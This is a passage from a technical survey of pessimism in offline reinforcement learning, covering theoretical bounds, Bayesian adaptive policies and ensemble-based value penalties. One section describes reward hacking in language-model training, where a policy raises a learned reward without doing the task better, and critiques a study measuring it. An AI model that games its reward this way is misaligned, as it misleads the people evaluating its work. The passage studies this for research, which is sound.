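where $V^{\pi}(s_1)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the initial state. The average runs over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits, so thin data elsewhere do no harm.

In a deterministic environment with few enough states to list, the penalty for each step of the best route is $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the step appears in the dataset and $\beta$ sets the scale. The bound on the loss is twice the sum of these penalties. If the route has ten steps and each appears 399 times, the bound is $2 \times 10 \times \beta/20 = \beta$. Halving it takes about four times as many records of that route, and extra records of other routes do not lower it. Since $\beta$ includes an unspecified constant and grows with the size of the task,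 the theorem is more informative about how the loss shrinks with more data than about how large it is.

Jin and colleagues trace the loss to two main sources. The first, which they call spurious correlation, occurs when a poorly covered trajectory looks good by chance and the learned policy favours it. The second is a lack of data on the best policy's trajectory. A valid penalty removes the first source, but they prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can remove the second in general. A dataset of mostly poor decisions can still be enough if it also contains many records of a good trajectory.

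Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the single-policy concentrability coefficient $C^*$. This is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the best policy visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. For discounted problems with $S$ states, a pessimistic algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return with a number of samples of order

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

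up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this order. A full table of transition probabilities has about $S^2A$ entries, so an agent can find a good policy with too little data to learn how the whole environment works. If the data lack a step that the best policy needs, $C^*$ is infinite. Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

This sample size depends on a penalty that includes a term of the form $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)/N}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the variance of the next state's value. Randomness therefore raises the penalty, but only because the average of random outcomes takes more data to estimate. With unlimited data the term falls to zero, whereas an agent averse to randomness itself would still avoid the random option.

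All of these guarantees need a valid penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this requirement as a regression method with an error bound at every state and action, which is much more than a low average error. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), a study of rules for choosing successive medical treatments, points out that performance depends heavily on how tight the bound is. The guarantee fails if the penalty is too small, while too large a penalty makes the agent reject good actions that the data support reasonably well.

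### What worst-case analysis leaves open

The guarantee is strong when the data cover a good policy. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined what happens without that condition. They studied bandits, which are problems with a single state and a set of actions called arms, where the dataset contains a fixed number of observations $n_i$ of each arm. The agent picks the arm with the highest

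$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average observed reward. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic.

They first show that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, provided that $\alpha$ stays within the width of the confidence intervals. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-observed arm. The agent cannot reliably tell whether that arm is the best or the worst.

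The two-action example shows the symmetry. Suppose that one action has 1,000 observations and the other has one, and that the agent uses the penalties of 0.09 and 2.96 from above, or adds them as bonuses. The expected losses are:

| Rule | Better action has 1,000 observations | Better action has one observation |
|---|---|---|
| pessimistic | below 0.001 | 0.97 |
| neutral | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| optimistic | 0.97 | below 0.001 |

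If both situations were equally likely, the neutral rule would have the lowest average loss. Pessimism is the best choice here only if the well-covered action is usually better.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule, there is a problem on which its loss is many times that of another minimax optimal rule, and that this ratio can grow without limit as data accumulate. But the losses in the proof are tiny. With 100 observations of each arm, the proof uses two arms whose means differ by 1, and the neutral rule picks the wrong one in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. A biased rule does even better on one version of the problem and worse on its mirror image.

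Xiao and colleagues recover a case for pessimism by dividing the loss on each problem by the error in estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is known. That error is about 0.03 in the table's left column and about 1 in the right. The worst ratio is about 1 for the pessimistic rule, 5 for the neutral and 31 for the optimistic. They prove that the pessimistic rule's ratio never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of observations. On some sequences of datasets, the ratios of the other two rules outgrow any such limit.

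This weighting heavily discounts pessimism's losses when the best arm has hardly any data, which is where pessimism does badly. It is convincing only to someone who already thinks those cases matter less. Jin and colleagues' optimality result has a similar weighting, since it compares the loss with the uncertainty along the best policy's trajectory.

A count of how often each rule wins gives pessimism more independent support. Suppose that $m$ of $k$ arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule has a smaller upper bound on its loss than the optimistic rule with probability at least

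$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

This is one half for two arms, but 99.6% for ten arms of which five have unlimited data. The optimistic rule has the advantage only if the data rule out all the bad arms, while the pessimistic rule needs only one good arm with plenty of data. The theorem compares bounds, but simulations of the actual losses agreed with it. With two arms, each rule won half the time, and the pessimistic rule's share of wins approached 100% as the number of arms grew. In simulations with 100 arms, the optimistic rule won when the data contained few observations of the best arms and many of the rest.

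### The Bayesian objection

So far the agent has had no prior over the values of actions. Suppose instead that the true values of ten actions are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that each estimate has standard normal noise. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that action averages only 1.09. An agent given both distributions halves every estimate to get the posterior mean, so it predicts 1.09 on average for that action. This removes the overestimate without any penalty. Noisier estimates are corrected more, but towards the average value of such actions rather than the worst plausible value.

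For sequential problems, the two principles lead to different objectives. Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. A fully pessimistic agent maximises the return in the worst environment from a plausible set $\mathcal{U}$, while a Bayesian agent maximises the average over the posterior:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

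If the posterior is correct, the second objective is by definition the agent's expected return, so adding a penalty can only lower that return. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using this objective as treating unseen actions as uncertain instead of inherently bad. A good prior can also make up for missing data. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) models actions that share hidden features, so data on one action also give information about another. The loss, averaged over the prior, then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if the logged data do not cover every action.

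Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, show that the Bayesian objective also changes what kind of policy is best. Maximising it is equivalent to solving a problem in which each episode takes place in an environment drawn from the posterior, and the agent can see its state but not which environment was drawn. They call this an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for problems with hidden information. What happens during the episode provides clues about the environment, so the best policy generally depends on the history as well as the current state.

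The value of adapting is easy to calculate in the casino. Let the gambler have 100 pulls. Staying with the erratic machine earns 500 coins on average, and so does committing to the untried machine, which pays 1,000 or nothing. A gambler who pulls the untried machine once, and stays only if it pays, averages

$$\tfrac12 \times 1000 + \tfrac12 \times 99 \times 5 = 747.5$$

coins. If the machine turns out to be worthless, the test has cost 5 coins. With only one pull, the same test would have no advantage, because the gambler could not use the result.

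Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy that ignores history can perform far worse than the best adaptive one. In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and an image indicates which one is unlocked. If a policy without memory misreads the image, it tries the same locked door for the rest of the episode, whereas an adaptive policy tries another door.

Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of weighted critics. During an episode, it lowers the weights of critics whose predictions do not fit the observed rewards and transitions, and the policy chooses actions by the weighted average. In the door task, it often succeeded even when only one critic had read the image correctly. A policy based on lower confidence bounds did poorly in those cases because the mistaken critics lowered the estimated value of the correct door.

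The advantage was smaller in other tests. After training on data from 200 mazes, APE-V succeeded 31% of the time on unseen mazes, compared with 23% for the conservative version. With 1,000 training mazes the figures were 79% and 75%, a gap no larger than the reported error. The gains on D4RL were minor. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this is because those datasets are rarely consistent with several distinct hypotheses. The D4RL version also built on a pessimistic algorithm, so it did not test Bayesian neutrality by itself.

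### NEUBAY and long rollouts

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* provides a more direct test. Its method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), learns an ensemble of environment models and trains a policy with memory to maximise average return across them, without penalising uncertainty.

The first experiment uses a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls per episode. One arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. The learned reward models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the unseen arm, so an agent with a large enough penalty never tries it. The Bayesian agent tries it briefly before committing to an arm. This trial slightly reduces its total reward when the unseen arm is worse and clearly increases it when the unseen arm is better.

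In larger problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values that it had suppressed. NEUBAY controls them with long model rollouts. Over $k$ simulated steps, the target for the critic is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j \hat r_j + \gamma^k Q(\hat h_k, \hat a_k),$$

where $\hat h_k$ is the simulated history so far. The last term is bootstrapped, which makes it the part most prone to overestimation. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this term has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. Long rollouts therefore replace trust in the critic with trust in the learned models.

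NEUBAY ends a rollout when the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the dataset, to stop the models' errors from accumulating. Uncertainty still limits what the policy can learn from, although it does not lower any reward. The models also use layer normalisation, a rescaling inside the network that limits how far a prediction can jump in one step. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. A stricter cut-off, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, shortened the rollouts and reduced the average score on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the actual returns.

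The full comparison covers 33 datasets. NeoRL uses the same simulated robots as D4RL but has narrower data. Adroit is a set of robot-hand tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based only) |
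| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based only) |

NEUBAY trails on every average, but it had the highest mean score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On the medium Walker2d data it scored 106.4, compared with a previous best of 95.5. On the medium Hopper data it scored 54.2, while the best conservative method scored 110.8.

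Adding a penalty to NEUBAY and leaving everything else unchanged gives a cleaner comparison. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties made almost no difference to the average score, and the largest reduced it to 57.4. Heavy penalties lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, as the bandit example predicts. But a penalty raised the medium Hopper score from 54.2 to 105.8, and the datasets that benefited needed penalties of different sizes.

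These scores are weaker evidence for adaptation than for dropping the penalty. When the researchers replaced the policy with one that used only the current state, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory made a large difference only in AntMaze, where removing it cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero.

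### When the posterior is wrong or a trial is dangerous

The Bayesian argument requires a correct posterior, and an offline agent has only an approximation. A policy that maximises the average over an ensemble is still maximising an estimate, so it can exploit errors the models share, just as it exploits errors in a critic. The spread of an ensemble also depends on its starting weights, as Young showed, so it may not match any reasonable set of beliefs. The quality of the approximation affects the results. Reducing NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowered its D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 65.9.

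Long rollouts also give the models' errors more steps to build up. Without layer normalisation, the predicted states in a HalfCheetah test diverged within about ten steps. Stopping a rollout when the models disagree strongly helps only if they disagree where their predictions are wrong. NEUBAY still has difficulty with AntMaze, partly because the robot's contacts with the ground are hard to model from narrow data, and adding a penalty made the results on AntMaze worse.

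Adaptation also requires that the agent survive its experiments. Steier's examples are a clinical trial, which cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment while an algorithm learns, and a vehicle controller, which must be reliable from the start. A correct posterior already accounts for such danger, so danger alone does not refute the Bayesian objective. Suppose the bad version of the untried machine takes 1,000 coins and ends the game. Testing it would then average $\frac12 \times 1000 - \frac12 \times 1000 = 0$ coins, so the Bayesian gambler would stay with the erratic machine and its 500.

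A good decision now depends on an accurate estimate of the probability of disaster. A gambler who puts the chance of the bad version below 25% will pull, and at an estimate of 5% expects 900 coins from a gamble whose true average is 0. An ensemble of 100 equally weighted models cannot represent a probability between 0 and 1%, so it will either miss a catastrophic environment that rare or overstate its probability. The NEUBAY paper itself suggests restoring uncertainty penalties in safety-critical applications. With a large enough penalty, the gambler avoids the untried machine without having to estimate the chance of disaster, but gives up 247.5 coins per game on average if a trial would have been harmless.

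## Penalties from disagreement among value estimates

A lower confidence bound requires a measure of uncertainty for every state-action pair. In small problems, uncertainty can be measured by the number of times each pair appears in the dataset. This doesn't work for continuous actions such as a robot's joint torques, because almost no action occurs twice. Model-free methods instead use the disagreement among several critics. They differ in how they turn this disagreement into a penalty and where in the training loop they apply it.

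### The minimum of several critics

Online actor-critic algorithms commonly train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, examined what this device can do by itself in offline learning. Their method, SAC-N, is soft actor-critic with $N$ critics instead of two. It processes each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$ as follows:

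1. The current policy chooses an action $a'$ in the next state $s'$.
2. Each critic estimates the value of that action, and the algorithm keeps the lowest estimate.
3. All $N$ critics move their estimates of $Q(s,a)$ towards the same target, $r + \gamma \min_j Q_j(s',a')$.
4. The policy shifts towards actions whose lowest estimate is high.

(The full target also contains soft actor-critic's usual bonus for varied behaviour.)

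The target contains no explicit uncertainty term, but the minimum acts as a penalty on disagreement. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j \le N} Q_j\Big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and not the policy. The expected minimum lies 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two critics, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.04 for five hundred. The first three figures are also the amounts by which the highest of 2, 10 or 100 noisy action values overshoots the truth. Taking the lowest estimate over critics therefore works against taking the highest over actions.

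Suppose the critics' estimates for a familiar action average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and those for an untried action average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. With two critics, the expected minimum is 4.89 for the familiar action and 5.44 for the untried one, so the policy moves towards the untried action. With ten critics, the expected minimums fall to 4.69 and 4.46, so the policy stays with the familiar action.

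In practice, critics learn from the same data, so their errors are not independent. If each pair of critics' errors has correlation $\rho$, the penalty is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as large as it would be if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.75, the penalty from ten critics is only 0.77 standard deviations of a single critic's error. The penalty does not account for error that all the critics share.

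To check whether the penalty falls on the right actions, An and colleagues trained ten critics on the medium HalfCheetah data and compared the recorded actions with random ones. Throughout training, the random actions had a larger spread of value estimates and received a larger penalty. The gap between the penalties widened as the number of critics grew.

The main competing method at the time was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded actions, without measuring how uncertain each estimate is. Over 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, ordinary soft actor-critic with two critics had an average score of 16.2, CQL 73.7 and SAC-N 84.5. On the medium Hopper data, the three scores were 0.8, 61.9 and 100.3. SAC-N also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, which would be expected if SAC-N penalises unfamiliar actions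 only where its critics disagree about them.

### Why SAC-N needed hundreds of critics

The Hopper results required between 200 and 500 critics. HalfCheetah needed 10, and Walker2d needed 20 on most datasets and 100 on the expert data. The larger ensembles are needed partly because the penalty grows very slowly with the number of critics, $N$. Going from 10 critics to 500 only roughly doubles it, from 1.54 to 3.04 standard deviations.

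An and colleagues found another reason in the critics' gradients, which describe how each critic's estimate changes with the action. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 5, and their estimates rise by 1.0 and 0.9 per unit in some direction. Two units away, they predict 7.0 and 6.8. The minimum, 6.8, is higher than 5, so the policy moves there, although both critics are extrapolating. If the slopes were 1 and −1 instead, the predictions would be 7 and 3, and the policy would stay where it was because the minimum, 3, is lower than 5.

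The general statement follows from a linear approximation. If the critics agree at the recorded action $a$, then at a distance $k$ in direction $w$ their variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a + kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w.$$

When the gradients of the value estimates are closely aligned, the variance among the estimates is small in at least one direction, so unfamiliar actions in that direction receive little penalty. On the medium Hopper data, the policy did badly when the gradients were closely aligned.

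The remedy, ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises alignment at the recorded actions:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big).$$

The weight $\eta$ sets how strongly EDAC pushes its critics to differ in slope. EDAC needed 50 critics on Hopper and 10 on the other two robots. Its average score was 85.2, slightly above SAC-N's. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 31 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 44 seconds and 5.1 gigabytes for a 500-critic ensemble.

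A more direct way to create disagreement is to reward the critics for predicting different values, but this did not work. On the expert Walker2d data, a weak version let the values explode and stronger versions drove them far too low. Returns were between 20 and 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. The direct method raised disagreement about recorded actions almost as much as about random ones. With EDAC, the standard deviation of the critics' predictions was 1.2 for recorded actions and 10.5 for random ones.

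Diversity mattered most when data were scarcest. In one task, a robot hand must align a pen, and the dataset contains only 25 human demonstrations, or about 5,000 transitions. SAC-N scored 9.5, plain imitation scored 25.8, and EDAC scored 52.1. However, EDAC used $\eta = 1000$ on this dataset, compared with 5 or less in locomotion, so the right amount of diversity varies greatly between tasks.

### Subtracting the standard deviation

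In SAC-N, the number of critics has two roles, because adding critics both improves the coverage of plausible values and makes the policy more cautious. An explicit penalty separates them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten critics and subtracted a chosen multiple of their standard deviation $u$. In their method, PBRL, critic $k$ has the target

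$$y_k = r + \gamma\big[\,Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\, u(s',a')\,\big].$$

This penalty alone did not control the critics' extrapolation. The target corrects the values of recorded actions, and values elsewhere change only as a side effect. Bai and colleagues therefore also train the critics on actions outside the data. They take a recorded state, draw ten actions from the current policy, and move each critic's estimate for such an action $\tilde a$ towards

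$$\tilde y_k = Q_k(s,\tilde a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\, u(s,\tilde a).$$

Actions outside the dataset have no recorded outcome, so the target for each critic is its current estimate minus a penalty. The penalty lowers the estimate for as long as the critics disagree. Training on nearby recorded actions counteracts this effect, and a floor of zero on the target stabilises early training. The critics nearly agree on actions close to the data, so those actions lose little value. Setting the target to zero for every action outside the dataset made the critics too pessimistic.

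Little of the caution comes from the penalty in the target for recorded actions, where the weight $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is only 0.01. The weight for out-of-distribution actions, $\beta_{\text{ood}}$, starts at 5 and decays to 0.2 as the estimates improve. The policy also maximises the minimum over the ten critics, which amounts to subtracting about another 1.54 standard deviations.

Bai and colleagues connect the penalty to the theory of pessimism. In a problem with few enough states and actions to list, if the critics behave like draws from a posterior with a normal prior and unit noise, their standard deviation is approximately

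$$u(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{s,a} + \lambda}},$$

where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of records of the pair and $\lambda$ reflects the prior. With $\lambda = 1$, this has the same form as the count-based penalty in pessimistic value iteration. The guarantee for larger linear problems needs the true Bellman target for actions outside the data, which an offline learner cannot know. Trained critics also need not behave like draws from a posterior, because their spread depends on their starting weights.

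PBRL averaged 74.4 on 15 locomotion datasets, where CQL averaged 67.4. An and colleagues' scores on the same datasets average 82.5 for SAC-N and 82.9 for EDAC, but they trained for three million steps and Bai and colleagues trained PBRL for one million, so the comparison does not show that the minimum is a better penalty than the standard deviation. PBRL's results do show that an explicit penalty works with ten critics on Hopper, where it scored 75.3 on the medium data, though with a standard deviation of 31 across five runs. Adding a fixed, randomly initialised network to each critic, to keep the ensemble diverse, raised that score to 81.6 and halved the standard deviation across runs.

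### When critics share a target

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic towards the same number. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this common choice can turn a penalty into a bonus. They compare two ways to train an ensemble whose final estimate is the mean minus one standard deviation:

- With independent targets, critic $i$ learns from $r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')$, using only its own estimate.
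- With a shared target, every critic learns from $r + \gamma\,\big[\text{mean} - \text{standard deviation}\big]$ of the estimates at $(s',a')$.

Their analysis covers very wide networks and a fixed policy. Let the matrix $C$ describe how strongly the estimate at each next state and action depends on the values fitted at each recorded state and action. Repeated Bellman updates then multiply quantities by

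$$B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$$

Let $e_i$ be the part of critic $i$'s random starting values that a round of fitting leaves in place at the next states and actions. After many updates, the penalties are

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B e_i)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[e_i^2\big]}.$$

When each critic is trained on its own targets, its errors carry through the updates, and the algorithm measures the spread among the critics at the end. Because a standard deviation cannot be negative, subtracting it either lowers the value estimate or leaves it unchanged. When the critics share a target, the algorithm measures the spread at each step and then propagates it through the matrix $B$. This can turn the penalty into a bonus, because $B$ can contain negative entries: when a network fits a higher value at one point, its estimate elsewhere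 may fall.

Suppose the one-step spread is 1 at the action of interest and 4 at another action, which has a weight of −0.5. With shared targets, the penalty is $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$, which raises the value of the action of interest by 1. With independent targets, the penalty is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 \times 16} \approx 2.24$ if the errors at the two actions are unrelated.

When all the weights are positive, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one. For ten steps with unrelated errors of size 1 and no discounting, the shared penalty is 10 and the independent one is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. A shared target can therefore be too cautious about one action and optimistic about another, and changing the size of the penalty does not fix this.

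Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how often the penalty becomes a bonus in small random problems with linear critics. In 221 of 1,000 runs, at least one action received a bonus. The problems were artificial, with only 25 transitions each, so this frequency does not carry over to robot data.

MSG ("model standard-deviation gradients") trains each critic on its own target. In most of the reported maze settings, the policy maximises the critics' mean estimate minus four or eight standard deviations. An optional term, similar to CQL's, lowers the values of the policy's actions. This helps when the data contain only good behaviour, because the critics then have no bad actions to learn from.

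The gains were largest on AntMaze, where the datasets contain arbitrary paths through the maze and the policy must combine parts of them into a route to the goal. The other comparison method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), does not estimate values for actions outside the dataset.

| AntMaze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
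| medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The strongest evidence for independent targets comes from changing two lines of the code so that the critics share targets. The program then failed completely on the AntMaze tasks with both 4 and 64 critics, whether the shared targets were based on the minimum or on the mean minus the deviation.

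The evidence from locomotion tasks is less clear. With four critics, shared targets that used the minimum did as well as MSG, but those that used the mean minus deviation did worse than a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum lost much of its performance on 7 of 12 datasets. This seems to conflict with SAC-N, which improved with hundreds of critics on Hopper. The extra CQL-like term may explain the difference, since An and colleagues found that CQL's score on the medium Hopper data fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with a hundred. The locomotion results show that the sign reversal, though a flaw in shared targets, need not ruin a policy in practice.

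Training 64 separate critics runs at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried faster ensembles, including one whose members share all but the last layer, which ran at 88% of the single network's speed. These ensembles did reasonably well in locomotion but failed on AntMaze with most settings. Members that share most of their weights can differ less in their value estimates.

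Pessimism about values also helps when the agent trains on simulated experience. Sims and colleagues apply it to states that short model rollouts reach only at their last step.

### Sets of plausible values

All of these penalties treat each action separately. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead considers the values of all actions in a state together. Its method, ERSAC (for "epistemic robust soft actor-critic"), applies to problems with a short list of actions. Each critic then gives a vector $q$ with one value per action, and the ensemble gives a cloud of such vectors. ERSAC draws a set $\mathcal{U}(s)$ around the cloud and evaluates the policy by the worst vector in the set:

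$$y = r + \gamma \min_{q \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s')} \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, q(a').$$

The shape of the set determines what counts as plausible.

- A box allows every action to take its lowest value at the same time. The paper proves that this case is SAC-N.
- A convex hull contains only the critics' vectors and their weighted averages, so the worst case is always a single critic's view of the whole policy.
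- An ellipsoid uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors. The policy's value becomes $\pi^\top\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top \Sigma\, \pi}$, its average minus a multiple $\Upsilon$ of its standard deviation.

Suppose one critic values two actions at 4 and 8, and another values them at 8 and 4. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 6 under both critics. The box combines the lowest value of each action and gives 4, while the hull and the ellipsoid both give 6. For a policy that always picks the same action, the box and the hull both give 4. The box therefore doesn't raise a policy's value for spreading its choices across actions with opposite errors. In the experiments, policies trained with the box were less random throughout training than those trained with the other sets.

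ERSAC can also replace the ensemble with an epinet, a single network that takes a random vector as an extra input. Each draw of that vector gives a different plausible set of Q-values. The network has one part that predicts the mean, a small trained part that adds variation, and a fixed random part that keeps predictions spread out where data are scarce. If the variation is linear in the random input, the Q-values follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, so the ellipsoid can be computed without sampling. On the LunarLander task, an epoch of training took 0.10 seconds this way, 0.35 with SAC-N and 0.56 with an ellipsoid around an ensemble.

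Every version still trains its value estimates on a shared target. The paper acknowledges that in an exact solution the estimates could all become the same function, leaving no disagreement to penalise, and relies on early stopping or fixed priors to prevent this. It does not test training each estimate on its own target.

The experiments use data collected by policies with different attitudes to risk. In Machine Replacement, a machine wears out over ten states, and the policy must decide when to replace it. The risk-seeking policy waits until state 9, the neutral one until state 7 and the risk-averse one until state 6, so each dataset lacks different decisions. All three policies take a random action 10% of the time. The table gives scores on the smallest datasets. The score before each arrow is for SAC-N, and the score after it is for an ellipsoid around 90% of the ensemble. A score of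 0 matches random behaviour, and a score of 100 matches a reference policy.

| Task | Risk-seeking data | Neutral data | Risk-averse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Replacement | 80 → 88 | 87 → 91 | 85 → 90 |
| RiverSwim | 37 → 66 | 56 → 62 | 49 → 52 |
| CartPole | 84 → 86 | 70 → 73 | 73 → 78 |
| LunarLander | 72 → 98 | 68 → 96 | 67 → 97 |

The ellipsoid did better in all twelve cases, but its advantage did not vary consistently with attitude to risk. It was largest on risk-seeking data in RiverSwim and nearly equal across the three risk attitudes in LunarLander. More data reduced the advantage, as one would expect of a penalty on epistemic uncertainty. In RiverSwim, the average gap fell from 13 points to 2 with ten times as many transitions, and in Machine Replacement, SAC-N moved slightly ahead.

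Only the behaviour policy was risk-sensitive in these tests. ERSAC maximises expected return under the worst plausible Q-values, and the scores measure average return, so the results do not show whether the learned policies avoid bad outcomes caused by chance.

The epinet version beat SAC-N on all five Atari games tested, by 5 to 20 points. It also beat CQL and IQL on Seaquest (49 to CQL's 47) and Hero (58 to IQL's 56), but these two leads are smaller than the variation across each method's three runs. CQL or IQL led on the other three games. The structured sets clearly improve on SAC-N when data are scarce, but so far they have not clearly improved on the best methods that use no ensemble penalty.

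### Reward models learned from human comparisons

Language-model training can run into the same problem. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. The language model, the policy in this case, is then trained to produce answers with high scores. If the comparisons are a fixed dataset, the reward model has to extrapolate to score unusual answers, and maximising the score favours answers that it overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score in this way without doing the task better.

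The corresponding remedy is to train several reward models and use their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. This avoids the flaw in shared targets, because reward models learn directly from the comparisons instead of from each other's estimates. Disagreement still can't reveal errors that all the models share. For example, every reward model can learn to favour longer answers if the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer them.

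In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, that cautious offline training protects a language model from later reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model, using three values of a coefficient $\beta$. This coefficient sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point, so the method constrains the policy rather than penalising uncertainty. They then trained each resulting policy online on school-level maths problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward.

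Their measure of hacking compares the learned reward with the share of correct answers, each divided by its starting value, and adds up the periods in which the learned reward is ahead. The total was 31.1 at the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest, so the most conservative offline training was followed by the most hacking by this measure.

The evidence is weak. Three settings would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The learned reward did worse for most of online training, and at the lowest $\beta$ the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that dividing by the starting values made the measure unstable. The same $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty in the online phase, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training.

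Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to conservative training making the policy's answers less varied, which they say lets it exploit the reward models' errors faster. Their measurements do not support this. The three policies had almost identical entropy before online training, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly during it. The proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with $\beta$, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish.

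Disagreement among the reward models rose with $\beta$, from an average of 1.80 to 2.09. The researchers measured this disagreement but did not subtract it from the reward, so the study does not test an ensemble penalty. A penalty proportional to disagreement would have been only 16% larger at the highest $\beta$ than at the lowest, although the measured hacking was almost five times as great. A direct test would train two copies of the same starting policy, one on the average score and the other on the average minus a multiple of the spread.

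## Penalties from disagreement among learned models of the environment

A model of the environment predicts only the next state and reward, which are recorded in every transition, whereas a critic predicts a long-run value that the dataset doesn't directly contain. Model-based methods use an ensemble of these models to estimate where one-step predictions are unreliable. Each model typically predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each simulated reward before training the policy on short model rollouts. The best-known methods differ mainly in the penalty they use.

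### The bound behind MOPO

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from the difference between a policy's return in the learned model $\hat M$ and its return in the true environment $M$. At each simulated step, the learned dynamics $\hat P$ may lead to better or worse states than the true dynamics $P$ would. With $V^\pi$ for the policy's true value function, the one-step error is

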